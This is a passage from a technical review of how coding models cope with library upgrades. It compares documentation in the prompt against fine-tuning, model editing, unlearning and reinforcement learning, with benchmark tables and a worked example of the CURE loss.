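| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 31.8% | 38.1% | 49.9% | 40.1% |
| Average of nine set-ups | 39.7% | 54.0% | 44.8% | 65.4% | 50.2% |

A single error report raised average precision by 11 points and the resolving rate by 5 points. Many of the broken tests had therefore failed because of an easily fixed crash, but most of the missing behaviour was still not implemented. The report may also have helped by revealing names that the hidden tests expected.

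The description mattered even more than the error report. In one chain, from the testing tool pytest, Claude Opus 4.7's precision was 7.8% when it received only a statement of each problem, and 88.1% when the description also covered the expected behaviour and what had to stay unchanged. The experiments ran in April and May 2026, and the strongest current models would probably score higher.

Most programmers face upgrades as users of a library that has changed. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) collects 203 library upgrades from real projects in which the new version broke the existing code. Coding agents had to install the new version and adapt the project, and hidden tests checked the result. The best set-up, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, solved 100 of the 203 tasks. Only ten tasks were in Python, and it solved six of them.

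The most common problem, in 36.5% of the failed runs, was an incomplete migration. In one Go project, a new version of the GitLab library changed the type of its ID numbers. Two agents updated the code that called the library but left a helper function that converted the numbers back to the old type. In 31.5% of the failed runs, the adapted code ran but gave the wrong result for the new version. Language models assigned these labels. Two models agreed only moderately, and a third resolved their disagreements.

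Agents mostly worked from the installed library's code and test results. The best set-up ran tests or builds in 169 of its 203 runs but consulted documentation or release notes in only 18. Codex, with the same model, consulted them in 97 runs and solved 99 tasks, so reading more documentation did not alone lead to more correct upgrades. Luo and colleagues then wrote a skill with instructions for agents to read the migration guide, update every affected file and test the changes. With it, Copilot CLI solved about 15 more tasks (15.0%) and Codex about 6 more (6.1%).

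## Updating the model's own knowledge of libraries

Documentation in the prompt helps only with the request that includes it. The alternative is to change the model's weights so that it writes the current call without being told. Researchers have tried four ways:

- Further training, or fine-tuning, continues ordinary training on text about a library change or on code that uses the new version.
- Model editing changes the weights to replace one piece of knowledge and aims to leave the rest alone.
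- Unlearning lowers the probability that the model writes the old function.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write answers, scores them and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Most of the experiments below use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so one graphics card is enough. The models trained this way had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026.

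### Training on invented changes

Research on updating a model's knowledge of libraries started with *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of invented library changes. GPT-4 made up 161 changes to 54 functions in seven Python packages, then wrote the changed functions and 670 tasks that require them. One change gave `numpy.argsort` a `reverse` argument for sorting in descending order. The researchers avoided real changes because newer models would soon be trained on them, and they acknowledge that this makes the benchmark less realistic.

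A task counts as solved only if the answer passes every test with the changed function installed and fails at least one with the original function, which excludes solutions that work without the change. The table shows the share of tasks solved with one attempt, and the HumanEval score before and after training on examples.

| Model | Unchanged | Update in the prompt | Trained on the documentation | Trained on examples | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
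|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% | 39.8% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% | 49.3% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% | 67.1% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 34.1% | not tested | not tested | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9% | 58.7% | not tested | not tested | | |

Training on the documentation taught the models nothing they could use and lowered their HumanEval scores by 9 to 11 points. Training on worked examples helped the models with new tasks, although GPT-4 had written both the examples and the tests. This training also badly damaged general coding ability in two of the three models.

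Liu and colleagues trained the models on one change at a time, so their results do not show whether a model could learn hundreds. The two large models did better with the update in the prompt than any small model did after training.

### CodeSync and real signature changes

Wang, Chu and colleagues argued in *CODESYNC* (ICML 2025) that invented updates could give a biased picture. They compared function signatures in older and newer releases of pandas, NumPy, SciPy, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Flask. From about 6,000 changes, they kept 220 functions, methods and class constructors for which they found at least 15 real calls on GitHub.

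DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each call twice, once for the old signature and once for the new. For example, `flask.json.load(file, app=app)` became `flask.json.load(file)`, because Flask had dropped the `app` parameter. Ten pairs for each function were used for training and five for testing. The signature changes are real and the test contexts are new to the trained model, but DeepSeek-V3 wrote the calls treated as correct.

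The researchers trained five open models using five methods. Two were ordinary fine-tuning, with and without LoRA. The other three, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, are preference methods, which train on the old and new calls and make the new one more likely relative to the old.

| Measure | Before training | Best method for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the arguments (text overlap with the reference, 0 to 100) | 5.9 to 8.4 | 23.9 to 31.6 |
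| Choosing the right call out of four | 10.9% to 32.6% | 7.9% to 37.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.3 on the first measure without any extra training, so the small models overtook it. Wang and colleagues call the absolute scores low. But the scores measure overlap with a reference, which penalizes valid calls that use different optional arguments, and nobody ran the code.

On the four-way choice, where guessing would give 25%, the gains were small. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 31.3% to below 8% with every method because it stopped answering in the required format. HumanEval scores mostly did not fall much, but in 4 of the 25 combinations of model and method, the chance of solving a task within five attempts fell by more than a tenth.

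Ten examples per function were about enough, and 20 or 50 added little. Methods were harder to learn than functions, probably because the model must first identify the object's type.

### Editing one function at a time

Model editing grew out of research on factual knowledge. Techniques like MEMIT find the layers where a model seems to store a fact and rewrite the link between a key ("the prime minister of the UK") and a value (the name). *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) calls such methods fundamentally inapplicable to code, which has no such clear key-value pairs.

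Lin and colleagues tried model editing with the code before a call as the key and the call as the value. With four techniques of this type, the models produced the current function in at most 9.4% of the prompts used to edit them.

The benchmark EDAPIBench uses real pairs of outdated and current functions that Wang, Huang and colleagues collected in 2024. It tests an edited model on the edited prompt, a reworded version of it, a different program that needs the same function, and five unrelated prompts. The best of ten existing methods was AdaLoRA, a form of LoRA that gives more capacity to the more important parts of the network. With AdaLoRA, the model produced the current function for 98% to 99% of edited prompts, but on unrelated prompts it kept its earlier choice of function only about half the time.

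The researchers then developed AdaLoRA-L, which measures how strongly the weights in each layer affect the prediction of a function's name. It freezes the layers that matter for all functions and edits only the four or eight that matter most for the function being updated. The next table compares it with ReplaceAPI, the earlier tool that leaves the weights unchanged and swaps the function's name while the model writes.

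| Model | Method | Edited prompts: exact line | Other programs: current function | Other programs: exact line | Unrelated prompts: same function as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | AdaLoRA-L | 63.9% | 74.3% | 21.4% | 88.1% |
| | ReplaceAPI | 22.8% | 97.2% | 22.8% | 99.2% |
| CodeGemma 2B | AdaLoRA-L | 91.9% | 84.3% | 17.1% | 85.8% |
| | ReplaceAPI | 21.7% | 96.6% | 22.7% | 98.0% |
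| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | AdaLoRA-L | 89.7% | 75.3% | 10.3% | 80.0% |
| | ReplaceAPI | 13.3% | 97.6% | 14.2% | 86.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that AdaLoRA-L is better at getting the arguments right. This is true of the edited prompts, but the model had been trained on the exact lines it was then tested on. In other programs, ReplaceAPI scored higher on the function and slightly higher on the whole line. Editing taught the models to use the new function in unseen contexts at least about three-quarters of the time, but not to call it more accurately than ReplaceAPI's simple swap does. HumanEval scores hardly changed.

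### An unlearning objective, step by step

The simplest form of unlearning is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted code. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, found that it and similar methods are not selective enough for code. In a test with copyrighted code, the models lost about 90% of the target code but also more than 60% of their coding ability. Some refused to write code, and others repeated line breaks or produced invalid syntax.

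Their own method, PROD, takes the probability of the unwanted token and shares it among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities.

Neither method says what the model should write instead. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, added this in a method called CURE. For each piece of code, let *o* be the average probability per token that the model gives to the line with the old function, and *n* the same for the line with its replacement. (The average is a geometric mean.) One version of CURE then minimises this quantity, here in a rearranged form:

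*L* = (2/β) × ln(1 + *o*ᵝ) + λ × ln(1 + *o*/*n*)

The first term falls only when the old line becomes less likely, while the second also falls when the new line becomes more likely. The constant β controls how strongly the first term affects training, and λ sets the weight of the second. The researchers used β = 0.1 and λ = 1.

For example, `torch.linalg.svd` replaces `torch.svd`, which factorises a matrix. Suppose the model starts with *o* = 0.8 and *n* = 0.4. These need not add up to 1, because each is an average over the tokens of a different line.

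| State of the model | *o* | *n* | First term | Second term | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.4 | 13.6 | 1.1 | 14.7 |
| Old line suppressed, new line suppressed too | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 0.7 | 12.4 |
| Old line suppressed, new line promoted | 0.1 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.1 | 11.8 |

The first term doesn't distinguish between the last two rows, so a model trained on it alone may drop `torch.svd` and write something unrelated. The second term favours `torch.linalg.svd`.

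Tran and colleagues tested CURE on four models with real pairs of old and new functions. When StarCoder2 3B completed the outdated code used in training, the results were:

| Training | Old function | Its replacement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% |
| PROD | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| CURE with PROD | 4.2% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

The evidence for unseen contexts is weaker. The researchers tested these on up-to-date code, where the models had used the old function in only 5% to 11% of completions to begin with. On this code, CURE with PROD raised StarCoder2's use of the replacement by a relative 40%, compared with 30% for PROD alone.

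HumanEval scores fell by 1.4 to 2.8 points, depending on the model. StarCoder2's score fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, a loss of about a sixth, which is more than the "minor degradation" the researchers describe. They did not check whether calls to unrelated functions changed.

### Eight unlearning methods compared

In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They took real programs that call the current function, had each of three small models complete them five times, and kept a program only if the model wrote the old function at least once. This left more than 7,000 cases, half used for training and half as unseen contexts.

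The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B on the unseen half. The fourth column gives the share of alternatives in the original five completions, excluding the old function and its replacement, that still appeared after training. Sampling is random, so even an unchanged model would probably score below 100%.

| Method | Old function | Its replacement | Other alternatives kept | Unrelated prompts: same function | HumanEval |
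|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.9% | 20.0% | | | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0% | 4.0% | 19.7% | 53.4% | 42.7% |
| Random labels | 0.1% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| PROD | 12.7% | 15.5% | 30.1% | 76.1% | 45.7% |
| NPO | 12.9% | 28.1% | 34.9% | 91.6% | 53.1% |
| Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 33.9% | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.7% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 43.0% | 4.3% |

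The random labels method trains the model to follow the prompt with unrelated text, which destroyed its ability to code. NPO makes the old line less probable than it was in the original model. Gradient difference, which the researchers recommend, combines reverse training on the old function with ordinary training on the alternative the model had written most often.

Gradient difference worked less well on the other two models. Both almost stopped using the old functions, but their use of the replacements rose by only 0.7 percentage points for StarCoder2 and 2.9 for DeepSeek-Coder. On unrelated prompts, StarCoder2 chose the same function as before in 85% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder in 76%.

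The result for AdaLoRA-L contradicts the earlier paper, which reported almost no loss on HumanEval. The two papers share three authors, so a misunderstanding of the method probably doesn't explain the difference. The earlier edits were apparently tested one at a time, while here the model was trained on thousands of cases for about 80 functions. Side effects too small to notice after one edit could add up over many.

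Success also depended on the library and on when the function was deprecated. After gradient difference, the old function remained in 14% to 21% of completions for SciPy but in at most 2.4% for TensorFlow. For StarCoder2, the old function remained in 3.5% of completions if it was deprecated before the model's knowledge cutoff and in 16.0% if it was deprecated afterwards. The researchers suggest that a model is harder to update if it was trained only on code in which the function was valid. However, only three functions were deprecated after the cutoff.

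### Rewarding the model for using an update note

In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make the model better at following a note in the prompt about a library change. The training does not store the new functions in the model's weights.

They took about 2,000 training items from real release notes of libraries such as NumPy and pandas. GPT-4 wrote old and new versions of a piece of code, and experts checked them. During training, the model received the old code and the note and had to produce the new code. A script then scored the answer:

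- Invalid Python scored −2.
- Valid Python scored 3.5 × *s* − 1.5, where *s* is the similarity to the reference, from 0 to 1. An identical answer scored 2, and one that was 80% similar scored 1.3.
- The answer gained or lost another point for its format.

A stricter version that rewarded only exact matches added 1.1 points to the test score instead of 7.4. Training compares several answers to the same question, and if none matches exactly, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

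The researchers tested the models on CodeUpdateArena's invented changes, which were new to them, with the note in the prompt.

| Model | Training | CodeUpdateArena pass@1 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| | Fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| | ReCode, better variant | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | None | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| | Fine-tuning | 53.4% | 64.0% |
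| | ReCode, better variant | 63.6% | 68.9% |

HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with more tests. ReCode's cost in general ability, about 2.4 points, was far lower than that of fine-tuning.

The pass rates include solutions that never use the changed function, so they can't be compared with those in the first table of this section. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, with the update in the prompt, passed 50.9% of the tasks but used the change to do so in only 11.8%. Some of ReCode's gain may therefore come from better programming in general. But Wu and colleagues found cases where the untrained model ignored the note and the trained one followed it.

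### Several correct continuations

Editing pushes the model towards one named replacement. Liu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal because a program can often continue in several reasonable ways. In their example, the function that checks whether an object is near its goal, the model originally compared the positions in several ways. After editing with AdaLoRA-L, all five completions used `torch.linalg.norm`. After gradient difference, two used `torch.linalg.norm`, three compared the positions in other ways, and none used `torch.norm`.

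Lin and colleagues partly answer this by including a prompt in their benchmark only if the model wrote the old function in all three attempts. But the model always picked the most likely token, so the three attempts were almost certain to agree, and their agreement does not show that the program had only one sensible continuation.

Tran and colleagues take the opposite view and count every answer that uses neither function as a mismatch. They criticise tools like ReplaceAPI for the assumption that each context has one correct replacement, but CURE's training pairs rest on the same assumption. CURE's objective is still milder than editing, because its second term is close to zero and has little further effect once the new line is much more likely than the old one.

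Only running the code could show whether the 69.7% of StarCoder2's answers that contained neither function were failures or good alternatives, and none of the three groups did this. Liu and colleagues explain that writing tests for more than 15,000 cases would have taken too many resources.

### Projects that still use the old version

A second objection is that removing a model's knowledge of an old function makes it worse at maintaining projects that need that function. If a project is pinned to a library version that lacks the replacement, the updated model would write a call that crashes.

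The editing and unlearning benchmarks can't detect this harm because they count every old call as a failure, whichever library version the program uses. None of the papers answers the problem directly. Their closest argument is that libraries eventually remove deprecated functions, which doesn't help a project that can't upgrade. ReCode largely avoids the problem because its model applies a change only when the prompt describes it.

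LoRA is another possible solution, which these researchers did not test. Because it leaves the original weights unchanged, a company could load the added matrices only for projects that use the new library version. It would then need a separate set of matrices for each combination of versions it supports.

### Cost compared with documentation

Changing the weights takes time once, while documentation adds tokens to every prompt. Lin and colleagues measured an average of 3.8 seconds per edit with AdaLoRA-L. ReplaceAPI generates part of the code twice, which added 0.9 to 1.8 seconds per completion. An edit would therefore save as much time as it took after about three completions that would otherwise have contained the old function. Such completions make up all of EDAPIBench but are much rarer in ordinary work.

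Unlearning about 80 functions together took much longer. In the comparison of eight methods, the average training time for models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters ranged from 4 hours with random labels to 11.7 hours with DPO. Gradient difference took 8.3 hours and used less than 14 gigabytes of memory. These figures exclude the work of collecting function pairs and examples and of checking the model for damage afterwards. A company has to repeat that work for every new model, and much of it for every library release.

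Documentation adds few tokens to the prompt if it is limited to a function's name and argument lists, as in the cloud-function tests by Jain and colleagues. The same page works with any model, including closed ones whose weights users can't change, and a developer can choose the page that matches the library version the project uses. But a person or a program has to find the right page first.

For strong models, providing documentation is a better default than updating the weights, since GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used documentation far better in 2024 than the small models did. Updating the weights makes most sense for small open models that complete code as a programmer types, because a search or a second generation would cause a noticeable delay.
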